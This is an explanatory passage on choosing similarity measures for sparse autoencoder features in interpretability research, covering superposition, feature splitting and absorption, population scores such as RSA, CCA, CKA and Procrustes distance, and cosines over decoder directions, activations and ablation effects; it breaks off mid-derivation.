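# How to choose a similarity measure for learned features, and what each measure hides

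## What learned features are and why they are compared

A learned feature is a recurring component of a neural network's internal activity. One feature might respond to the names of cities, another to computer code, another to the word "often". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, extract features by training a second, smaller network on the activity of the first. Each extraction produces thousands of features, and repeating it produces a somewhat different collection, so researchers often have to decide whether two features are the same, related or unrelated. A similarity measure helps them decide by scoring how alike two features are. Several measures are in common use, but each is based on a different aspect of a feature, so their results can conflict.

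### From activation vectors to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image model splits a picture into patches. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token or patch. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the list has 768 entries. It can also be seen as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, which is why people talk about directions in that space.

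Reading such a list one entry at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

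When features overlap, different mixtures of them can land on the same point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in a plane. Red points along (1, 0), and green and blue point 120 degrees to either side of it. A dark red (one third red) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on (1/3, 0). Allowing at most two colours in a mixture prevents these collisions, but it also rules out salmon and white. This condition is called sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many concepts are present at once.

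Elhage and colleagues studied how sparsity affects what tiny networks store when they have to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. Once each concept was absent from nine inputs in ten, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. It is less clear how far this result applies to large networks. Nobody has the true list of concepts for a real network, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats learned features as estimates.

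The standard tool for making the estimates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions:

a(x) ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼ(x) dⱼ

Here x is an input, a(x) its activation vector and b a fixed bias vector. Each dⱼ is a decoder direction, an arrow of length one. The feature activation hⱼ(x) is a number that is never negative and is zero for most features on any given input; where it is above zero, the feature fires. The product hⱼ(x) dⱼ is the feature's contribution, and the full set of features is the dictionary. The activations come from the other half of the SAE, the encoder, which in its plain form computes

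hⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ · (a(x) − b) + βⱼ)

with an encoder row wⱼ and an offset βⱼ for each feature. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the sum match a(x) closely while few features fire. It enforces the second aim with a penalty on the total activation, or with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations (a TopK SAE). "Few" is relative. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained dictionaries on image models in which an average of 76 out of 3,072 features fired per token in the sparsest case, and 552 out of 6,144 in the densest.

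Small numbers make this concrete. Suppose an invented network has activation vectors with three entries, and an invented dictionary for it has five features. The token is "Paris" in "She flew to Paris", and its activation vector is (4.4, 2.0, 0.9). Three features fire:

| Feature | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| city names | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| France | 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0) |
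| capitalised words | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| bias | | | (0.1, −0.2, 0.2) |
| sum | | | (4.3, 2.0, 1.0) |

The sum differs from the true vector by 0.1 in the first and last entries, and no feature accounts for that remainder. The 2 in the France row comes from the encoder, which first subtracts the bias from the activation vector, leaving (4.3, 2.2, 0.7). If the France feature has the encoder row (0, 1, 0) and the offset −0.2, its value is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2. The feature's encoder row and decoder direction are separate vectors, and training can change one without changing the other.

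### Direction, firing pattern and effect

Another feature could resemble the France feature in its direction, its firing pattern or its effect. The France feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is the same on every input. Its firing pattern is how strongly it fires on each input, such as 2 on this "Paris", perhaps 3 on "Lyon" and 0 on "Tokyo". Its effect is how removing the feature changes the network's output. This removal, called an ablation, subtracts the feature's contribution, (1.2, 1.6, 0), from the activation vector, and the later layers then run on the result, (3.2, 0.4, 0.9). If the model then gives "France" a lower probability as a coming word, that drop is part of the effect.

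*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate similarity measure on each of these parts. This separation is right because the encoder determines when a feature fires but not the direction it points in. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK SAE can learn the correct decoder direction for a concept while that feature almost never fires on the concept, because other features usually have larger activations. A feature's effect depends on both parts and on the later layers, which may amplify one direction and barely respond to another.

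Two features could also count as similar if people describe them in the same words. Researchers commonly get such descriptions by showing a language model the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and asking for a sentence or two. Agreement between these descriptions is a fourth possible measure, and it carries some information. In *Position*, which argues for features that recur from run to run, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries with closely matching directions also tend to get similar descriptions.

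An explanation is a second model's guess, and it can be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published explanation was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature, which responded to code in the programming language Dart. People also see patterns in random material. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues recount, annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top passages for random directions, compared with 80% for the model's own coordinates. And according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the procedure, including the explaining model and the wording, account for most of the variation in explanation scores. Comparing two explanations would mix these errors and procedural effects with any difference between the features. Suvorikova and colleagues leave this measure out of scope, and the rest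 of this report does not use it.

### What the comparisons are for

What counts as similar depends on why somebody is asking. Take an imagined feature that fires on the word "Monday".

The most common reason to compare features is to find the same feature again after retraining. An SAE's initial weights are random and set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds contain partly different features. The numbering is also arbitrary, so feature 1,817 in one run need not correspond to feature 1,817 in the next. Someone who has labelled the first dictionary by hand would like to know which feature in the second can take the label "Monday", and a "Tuesday" feature would be a wrong match. Reusing labels saves work, which Song and colleagues list among the benefits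 of consistent features, along with results that other groups can reproduce.

A feature may have no single counterpart in a wider dictionary. The wider dictionary might have one feature for "Monday" in dates and another for "Monday" in phrases such as "Monday morning", in which case the narrower dictionary's single "Monday" feature corresponds to the pair. Another reason to compare dictionaries is to find out what the wider one holds that the narrower one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, test this by inserting features from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature brings new information. If it gets worse, the narrow dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

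Someone tracing the "Monday" feature into another layer may be looking for a later feature that it helps to produce, such as one that makes the model more likely to write "Tuesday". The two features need not look alike. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, 2026) search for cases where an earlier feature and an update inside the next layer together produce a later feature. They stress that two features can write in similar directions without being active on the same tokens, and without either one changing the other.

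Two separately trained models share no coordinate system, so the direction (1, 0, 0) in one does not correspond to (1, 0, 0) in the other. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared features of two transformers (the usual architecture of language models) by their activations on the same text and by the tokens whose probability they raise. The counterpart of a "Monday" feature is then the feature in the other model that activates on the same mentions of Monday or makes the same next tokens more likely.

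Grouping related features happens within one dictionary and, unlike the first task, should place "Tuesday" next to "Monday". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a feature family as several units that tend to activate together. Whether the days of the week fit this definition depends on how large a stretch of text "together" covers, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" appear in the same documents but rarely on the same token.

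The last task is to substitute one feature for another in an edit. Suppose one group has shown that ablating the "Monday" feature in its dictionary changes a model in some useful way. A second group, which has only its own dictionary, needs to know whether ablating its "Monday" feature would make the same change. A shared label or a loose resemblance is little help here, because the second ablation has to reproduce the effect of the first. Li studies this question in image models, where two features may point in the same direction but be active on different parts of a picture, so that removing them changes the output differently.

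### Splitting and absorption

Two properties of SAEs complicate all of these tasks. The first is splitting, in which one feature in a dictionary appears as several narrower features in another. Bricken and colleagues found a clear example in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for such strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 had one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Together, these three covered roughly the same strings as the original feature.

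Features can merge as well as split as a dictionary gets larger. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary has separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single feature for "blue square" that combines the two. A split also doesn't prove that the network itself makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with only two underlying features, where a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features did better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

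Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. For example, if every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, an SAE may learn one feature for India and another for "Asia except India" (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

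In a two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents "is the word *short*", so the token "sun" has the activation vector (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). One dictionary has a separate feature for each concept, and both features fire at 1 on "short", for a total activation of 2. A second dictionary keeps the S feature's direction but gives it the encoder row (1, −1), so it fires at 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Its other feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and fires at 1.41 on "short", which reconstructs (1, 1) by itself. Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens (up to rounding), but the second has a total activation of only 1.41 on "short", so training with a penalty on activation favours it.

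Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. A feature that otherwise tracked words beginning with S did not fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. Ablating the "short" feature sharply weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, ablating it had no significant effect. They report absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. The gaps follow no obvious rule. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature that might catch 95% of the words beginning with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

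In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) treats absorption as splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". This leftover category is harder to notice when comparing dictionaries. In the two-dimensional example, the S features of the two dictionaries have the same direction, but the second dictionary's S feature does not fire on "short". The two "short" features fire on the same tokens, but their directions are 45 degrees apart, and ablating the second dictionary's "short" feature also removes the information that the word starts with S.

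## Deciding which differences to ignore, with lessons from neuroscience

A dictionary is still the same dictionary if two of its features swap index numbers, so a useful similarity measure should give it the same score. A measure's invariances are the changes that don't affect its score. Choosing a measure is largely a matter of choosing its invariances, because they determine which differences count.

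Rotation and stretching are harder cases than renumbering. A rotation turns all the axes together, so each new unit (a coordinate of the representation, such as a neuron, an entry of an activation vector or a feature) is a blend of the old ones, but the distance between any two inputs stays the same. A stretch multiplies some axes by more than others, which changes the distances. Several popular measures ignore rotations, and one of them also ignores stretches. They were designed to compare whole populations of units, such as the neurons of two brain regions, and they give each pair of populations a single score. A dictionary is a population of features, so these measures can also compare two dictionaries.

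### Comparing brains without matching neurons

Neuroscientists comparing two brains cannot pair up the neurons. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out that individuals have different numbers of neurons, so a neuron-to-neuron correspondence cannot exist even within a species. Their study also had to compare data from different instruments. In two monkeys, electrodes recorded 674 single neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. In four people, a scanner measured blood oxygen in the same region, using 316 voxels, which are blocks of tissue about two millimetres across. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, so the units being compared were of different kinds.

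Monkeys and people saw the same 92 images of objects, and for each species the researchers calculated how different the response patterns were for every pair of images. That gives two tables with 4,186 pairs each, which can be compared entry by entry because their rows and columns stand for the same images. The correlation between the tables was 0.49, so pairs of images that produced very different patterns in monkeys tended to do so in people as well. The correlation was higher among animate objects (0.51) than among inanimate ones (0.20). Among the twelve human faces, the researchers found no significant correlation, though twelve faces make only 66 pairs.

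*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) turned this procedure into a general method for relating brain recordings, computational models and behaviour. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) calls its central step the "representational dissimilarity trick". The trick removes the need to match individual units in one system to units in the other, but the resulting table of distances doesn't show which neuron responded to what.

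### Four population scores

Suppose two populations respond to the same n inputs. The matrices X and Y contain their responses, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. X and Y may have different numbers of columns.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between each pair of rows of X, does the same for Y, and correlates the two sets of distances. The analyst chooses the distance, and a common choice is one minus the correlation between the two rows, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rows, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. The analyst also chooses how to correlate the distances, and often uses a rank correlation, which compares only their order.

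Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums on its own side, up to p pairs, where p is the number of units in the smaller population. The usual score is the mean of the resulting correlations ρ₁, …, ρₚ or the mean of their squares.

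*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. To compare two representations, X and Y, CKA starts from a table of inner products between inputs for each one. It treats each table as one long list and takes the cosine between the two lists. The numerator of that cosine equals the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of X and every unit of Y, so CKA can also be computed from the units without building the tables.

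Procrustes distance is how far apart X and Y remain after Y is rotated, and reflected if that helps, to bring it as close as possible to X. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) places it in a larger family of distances that differ only in which transformations of Y they allow.

In the formulas below, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, Q is any rotation or reflection, and each column of X and Y has mean zero. For Procrustes distance, X and Y are also scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1.

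| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of inputs | renumbering; rotation and uniform scaling if d is Euclidean distance |
| CCA | (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p | any invertible linear map, including rotations and stretches |
| linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance | smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all Q | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |

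The Procrustes formula needs X and Y to have the same number of columns. Williams and colleagues pad the narrower matrix with zeros or reduce both to a common width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a version that works directly for unequal widths, √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗), where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions.

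Whether RSA is rotation-invariant depends on the distance it uses, though researchers often list it among the rotation-invariant measures. It is invariant with Euclidean distance but generally not with correlation distance. Correlation distance subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. Two studies that both report "RSA" may therefore have ignored different things.

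### A stretched axis

A small example shows how far the four can diverge. Take two units whose activities are uncorrelated and vary equally, and multiply the first unit's activity by ten. With suitable scaling, XᵀX has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY has 100 and 1, and YᵀX has 10 and 1. So

CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√2 × √10,001) = 101 / 141.4 ≈ 0.71

CCA stays at 1 because a weight of one tenth on the first unit undoes the stretch. Procrustes distance rises from 0 to about 0.67, out of a maximum of 1.41.

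The RSA score depends on where the inputs lie. With Euclidean distance and rank correlation, the same stretch gives an RSA score of 0.87 for four inputs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), but exactly 0 for inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Before the stretch, the units are uncorrelated and equally variable in both cases, and CKA is 0.71 for both.

The choice of inputs matters in real data too, not only in the extreme case of four points. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested this on vowels in fifteen languages, using the resonances of the vocal tract as an independent reference for how the vowels should be arranged. The RSA score for matching that arrangement was 0.0545 higher for pre-trained speech and audio models than for simple spectral features. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved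 this gap by 0.146 on average. Such changes preserved the rankings of the models but not the rankings across languages. For dictionaries, the corresponding choice is which tokens to include, and a reported score means little unless that choice is reported with it.

### The dispute over CCA, CKA and true distances

One reasonable argument for ignoring stretches is that the next layer can undo them. If a layer passes its activations straight to a fully connected layer, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the matrix's inverse leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues credit this argument to Raghu and colleagues, who used it to support CCA.

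Kornblith and colleagues think CCA ignores too much, partly because of a theorem. If a representation has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the inputs' patterns are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn those patterns into any other linearly independent set. Every measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give all such representations the same score. This matters for dictionaries because they are wide. CCA could give a perfect score to two unrelated dictionaries with 3,072 features each, compared on 2,000 tokens, as long as each dictionary's activations on those tokens were linearly independent.

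The rest of the objection concerns scale. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which activity varies most, at least in the linear case. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to agree on these directions. CCA gives a direction with a thousandth of the largest direction's variance the same weight as the largest. CKA weights the overlap between each pair of directions by the variance along both, which is why it gives 0.71 in the example.

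They supported this with a test on ten image networks of identical design, trained from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for CCA using the mean correlation and 10.6% using the mean squared correlation. The gap didn't appear on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and CCA with the mean squared correlation was slightly ahead of most of the others, including linear CKA. The test also only measures how well a score distinguishes layers, so a score could do well on it and still be poor at distinguishing features.

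Williams and colleagues, including Kornblith, raised a different complaint, that CCA, RSA and CKA scores are not true distances, or metrics. A metric is zero only for things that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. These scores violate the triangle inequality.

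Suppose two units, a and b, are uncorrelated and equally variable. Population A contains only a, population C contains only b, and population B contains both. The CKA is 0.71 between A and B, 0.71 between B and C, and 0 between A and C. If dissimilarity is one minus CKA, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.59, but the distance from A to C is 1. A clustering program could put A and C in the same group because both are close to B, although they share nothing. Williams and colleagues show that existing scores can often be modified to fix this problem. For the average CCA correlation, they use the angle whose cosine is the score. Doing the same with CKA in this example gives angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees, so the distance from A to C no longer exceeds the sum of the other two.

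Violating the triangle inequality does no harm in a single comparison between two dictionaries, but it can lead to a false conclusion when someone infers that A matches C because A matches B and B matches C. Changing the measure to satisfy the inequality leaves its invariances the same, though, and for dictionaries the invariance to rotation is the larger problem.

### Why a rotation-invariant score cannot match features

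Suppose a dictionary has a feature c for academic citations and a feature k for Korean text, with uncorrelated and equally variable activations. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (c + k) / √2 and v = (k − c) / √2

The unit u rises with both Korean text and citations, while v rises with Korean text and falls with citations. A researcher wouldn't want to call either one a feature. The highest cosine between either u or v and an original unit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. But CKA and CCA between the old pair and the new pair are still exactly 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

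In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.71 might still suggest a loose relationship. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, a random rotation leaves each unit's best cosine only a little over 0.1, while CKA stays at 1.

To propose a dictionary is to claim that the network's activity is made of these particular features and not of blends of them. A rotation-invariant score can't test that claim, because it equals 1 when a dictionary is compared with a rotated version whose features are all mixtures of the originals. A high score therefore can't show that two dictionaries hold the same features. A low score on feature activations is more informative, because it rules out the possibility that the dictionaries have the same features, firing equally strongly, in a different order. Two such dictionaries would score 1.

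Comparing two dictionaries' reconstructions, the sums of their features' contributions, is even less useful. Both dictionaries were trained to reproduce the same activation vectors, so if both succeed, their reconstructions are nearly identical whatever features they contain. In the earlier "starts with S" example, the two reconstructions would be identical by any of the four scores, even though the dictionaries' S features fire on different words.

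### Scores that keep single units

The alternative is to allow only renumbering of the units. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this for four image networks that differed only in their random seeds and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded how strongly each unit responded across a large set of images and correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

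They then paired the units in two ways. In a semi-matching, each unit takes its best partner in the other network, and several units may take the same one. In a one-to-one matching, each unit gets a different partner, and an algorithm maximises the total correlation. The two methods agreed for most units. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1, and the worst semi-matched pairs were near 0.3. Where the methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a group of related patterns, such as human faces, where the other uses five. One-to-one matching can then produce five good pairs, but the sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but often differ in the axes within them.

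One-to-one matching requires populations of equal size. Semi-matching doesn't, but it gives inflated scores when matching to a wide population, because a population with enough units contains a good match for almost any unit. Khosla and Williams give an example in which network X has three units, network Y has three unrelated units, and network Z has copies of all six. Semi-matching gives a score of 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, although X and Y have nothing in common.

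Their remedy, soft matching, lets a unit divide itself among several partners. Each unit of X has 1/Nₓ of a total weight of one to give away, where Nₓ is the number of units in X, and each unit of Y must receive 1/Nᵧ. The score is the largest weighted sum of correlations that any such division can reach:

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the weight assigned from unit i of X to unit j of Y. If the populations have the same size, the best assignment pairs the units one to one, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs. In the example, each unit of X has a total weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other 1/6 goes to a unit uncorrelated with it, so the score is 0.5. Khosla and Williams also define a distance on the same principle. It satisfies the triangle inequality because it is an instance of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving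 material with the least total work.

Soft matching suits a feature that splits, since its weight can be divided among all of the narrower features. But soft matching also gives every feature in a dictionary an equal share of the total weight, which is a strong assumption when one dictionary is much wider than the other. Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 features contains exact copies of all 512 features of a smaller one, and its remaining features are uncorrelated with them. Each feature in the smaller dictionary can place only an eighth of its weight on its copy, so the score is 0.125. Semi-matching from the smaller dictionary to the larger one would give 1. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how alike the dictionaries are as wholes, and the second measures how fully the larger one contains the smaller.

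### Whether networks agree on their axes

A score that compares individual units is useful only if the network's axes are meaningful. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's axes and measuring the soft-matching score. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference on average, but the score fell steadily as the rotation grew. This held for image networks that differed in seed, design or training images, in both early and late layers. The units therefore match better than chance.

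Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that the match is far from complete. They first rotated the values inside an image network just before the step that sets negative values to zero, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything after it. Accuracy dropped substantially. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, accuracy fell about as much as if those layers had been left untrained. So how well a network works depends on its axes. They then compared networks from different seeds, renumbering the units to match as closely as possible. Average agreement hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones.

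These results are compatible if many different sets of axes work well and training settles on one of them, with some axes more common than others. Brown and colleagues also found that two networks agreed a good deal more when they shared a few frozen early layers, so part of the difference seems to come from the early layers.

*Contravariance Theory* is more optimistic. In it, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, two networks whose layers agree up to a linear map (plus a constant shift) must also agree on single axes. The proof uses the operation max(0, z), which puts a kink in a unit's response where z crosses zero. A linear map can't remove a kink. If two networks agree up to such maps both before and after this operation, their kinks must fall in the same places, so their individual units must correspond. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of measure matters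 little for networks that solve hard tasks.

These conditions are demanding, however. The guaranteed share of matched axes is the smallest number of units the task requires divided by the number in the layer, so the guarantee is strong only when the layer has few extra units. SAE dictionaries are deliberately wide, and many different dictionaries can fit the same activations. They fall outside the conditions, so we would expect different seeds to give partly different features, as Paulo and Belrose found. Agreement between dictionaries on single axes therefore has to be measured.

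### When only the readable information matters

Some questions don't depend on single units, such as whether a later layer or a trained classifier can tell from a set of activations that a text is in Korean. If the layer or classifier reads the activations linearly, it computes a weighted sum of the units. When the activations are rotated, applying the same rotation to the weights gives the same sum on every input, without making the weights larger. The information is exactly as easy to read, so a measure that penalised the rotation would count a difference that doesn't matter for this question.

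*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) develops this into a general account. It defines usable information as how much a representation reduces the uncertainty of a reader chosen from a limited family, such as all linear readers. On this view, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance estimate how much usable information two representations share, each under its own restrictions on the reader. Two representations that differ for a weak reader can be equivalent for a stronger one.

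Whether a similarity score should fall in the earlier stretching example also depends on the decoder. A linear decoder whose weights can be any size recovers both units after the stretch, so CCA gives the right answer for it. But if the stretched activations are scaled back to their original total variance, the second unit shrinks to about a seventh of its former size, and the decoder needs a weight about seven times as large to recover it. A decoder trained in a way that discourages large weights may partly miss that unit, so a score that falls with the stretch is more accurate for that decoder.

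The monkey study was also about readable information, specifically which distinctions between objects each species represents. But even in brain research, ignoring the units can hide differences that matter. Khosla and Williams compared four image models with recordings from three visual pathways in the human brain. When they predicted each voxel's response from a weighted combination of model units, all the models and pathways scored much the same. Soft matching, a stricter measure, showed differences between them. Models trained to recognise objects fitted the pathway associated with object recognition better than they fitted the other two, and convolutional networks fitted that pathway better than transformers did. Neuroscientists would have predicted the first result, which is some evidence that soft matching picked up something real. However, the brain units were voxels, and nobody knows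 how well a voxel's tuning reflects that of the neurons inside it.

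## How direction, firing and effect can disagree

Scoring single features avoids the problem with rotations, but it doesn't settle whether to compare directions, firing patterns or effects. Suvorikova and colleagues write all three comparisons as cosines, which makes it possible to work out when two of them must agree and when they can conflict.

### Three cosines

Let j and k be features from two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same network. F stands for everything the network computes after that layer, up to some chosen output. In a language model the output is often the logits, which are the scores for every possible next token before the model turns them into probabilities. Ablating feature j on input x changes the output by

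eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x) dⱼ) − F(a(x))

In the formulas below, E[ ] is an average over inputs and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

| Measure | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| decoder similarity | dⱼ · dₖ | −1 to 1 |
| activation similarity | E[hⱼ hₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]) | 0 to 1 |
| causal similarity | E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[‖eⱼ‖²] E[‖eₖ‖²]) | −1 to 1 |

The cosine of two lists of numbers is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. For decoder similarity, each list is a decoder direction, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small. These directions already have length one, so the division has no effect. For activation similarity, each list has one entry per input, which records how strongly the feature fires on that input. For causal similarity, each list has one entry per pair of input and output, so a thousand tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 give 50 million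 entries.

Suppose the France feature fires at 2 on "Paris", 3 on "Lyon" and 0 on "Tokyo", and a feature from another dictionary fires at 1, 3 and 1 on the same tokens. Their activation similarity over these three tokens is (2 + 9 + 0) / (√13 × √11) ≈ 0.92. Activation similarity can't be negative, because the activations themselves are never negative.

Cosine similarity ignores magnitude. If one feature always fires ten times as strongly as another, their activation similarity is 1. Two features can also have a causal similarity of 1 even if one barely changes the output.

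### Direction and firing pattern

Decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other at all, even when the features reconstruct every activation vector exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions.

Two features can have the same decoder direction but never fire together. Let g be a unit vector, and let every activation vector be zg, where the strength z varies between inputs. One feature has activation z when z is at most 2, and the other has activation z when z is larger. Each is zero otherwise, and both have decoder direction g. On every input with nonzero strength, exactly one of them fires and contributes zg, so the reconstruction is perfect. The decoder similarity is 1, but the activation similarity is 0 because the product of the two activations is zero on every input.

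In the reverse case, the activation vectors have the form z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are directions at right angles. One feature writes g₁, the other writes g₂, and both fire with activation z. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

Splitting can produce something close to the first construction. The two narrow "Monday" features from the earlier example may write almost the same direction and never fire on the same token. The broad "Monday" feature would then have a high decoder similarity with both, but Suvorikova and colleagues show that its activation similarity with each is the square root of the narrow feature's share of the broad feature's energy (its summed squared activation). A narrow feature with a quarter of the energy scores 0.5, even though its activation matches the broad feature's wherever it fires.

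A penalty on activation discourages the second construction because a single feature pointing halfway between g₁ and g₂ could replace both with less total activation. The penalty favours absorption for the same reason. The proof shows that such a conflict is possible, but not that it is common.

Absorption causes both kinds of conflict at once. The two "starts with S" features from the earlier example have a decoder similarity of 1, but if the words that one of them misses account for a fifth of the other's energy, their activation similarity is √0.8, or about 0.89. The two "short" features have an activation similarity of 1 but a decoder similarity of 0.71.

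In trained dictionaries, too, a feature can match a concept's direction without firing when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a toy network with 22 well-represented concepts whose true directions were known. In a poorly trained dictionary, 17 of the 22 concepts had a feature that matched their direction with a cosine of at least 0.90 but never fired when the concept was present. A well-trained dictionary had two such concepts. One of the silent matches had a cosine of 0.9998. However, the test ignored the sign of the cosine, and some of the failures came from pairs of concepts that the network stores in opposite directions. A feature that fires for only one concept in such a pair can then count as matching both. Suvorikova and colleagues' decoder similarity keeps the sign, so it would give the feature's match with the other concept a score near −1.

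A larger test on artificial data suggests that the encoder causes much of the gap. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors from 3,072 known directions and trained a plain SAE on them. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.983 with the true ones, but the SAE's activations had an average correlation of only 0.833 with the true activations. The researchers then kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with a calculation that searched for the best activations on each input separately, which raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 true directions, the SAE failed to learn the directions (the average cosine was 0.367), and searching for better activations hardly helped.

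### What the later layers do to a direction

Causal similarity combines firing and direction, and in a simple case it is the product of two terms. Suppose that a small change δ in the activation vector changes the output by Jδ, where J is a matrix that is the same for every input. J contains the sensitivity of each output to each entry of the activation vector. Ablating feature j subtracts hⱼ(x) dⱼ, so its effect is

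eⱼ(x) = −hⱼ(x) J dⱼ

The inner product of two effects on one input is hⱼ(x) hₖ(x) (J dⱼ · J dₖ), since the minus signs cancel. Only the activations vary between inputs, so the average is E[hⱼ hₖ] (J dⱼ · J dₖ). In the same way, the average squared length of an effect is E[hⱼ²] ‖J dⱼ‖². Putting these into the formula for causal similarity gives

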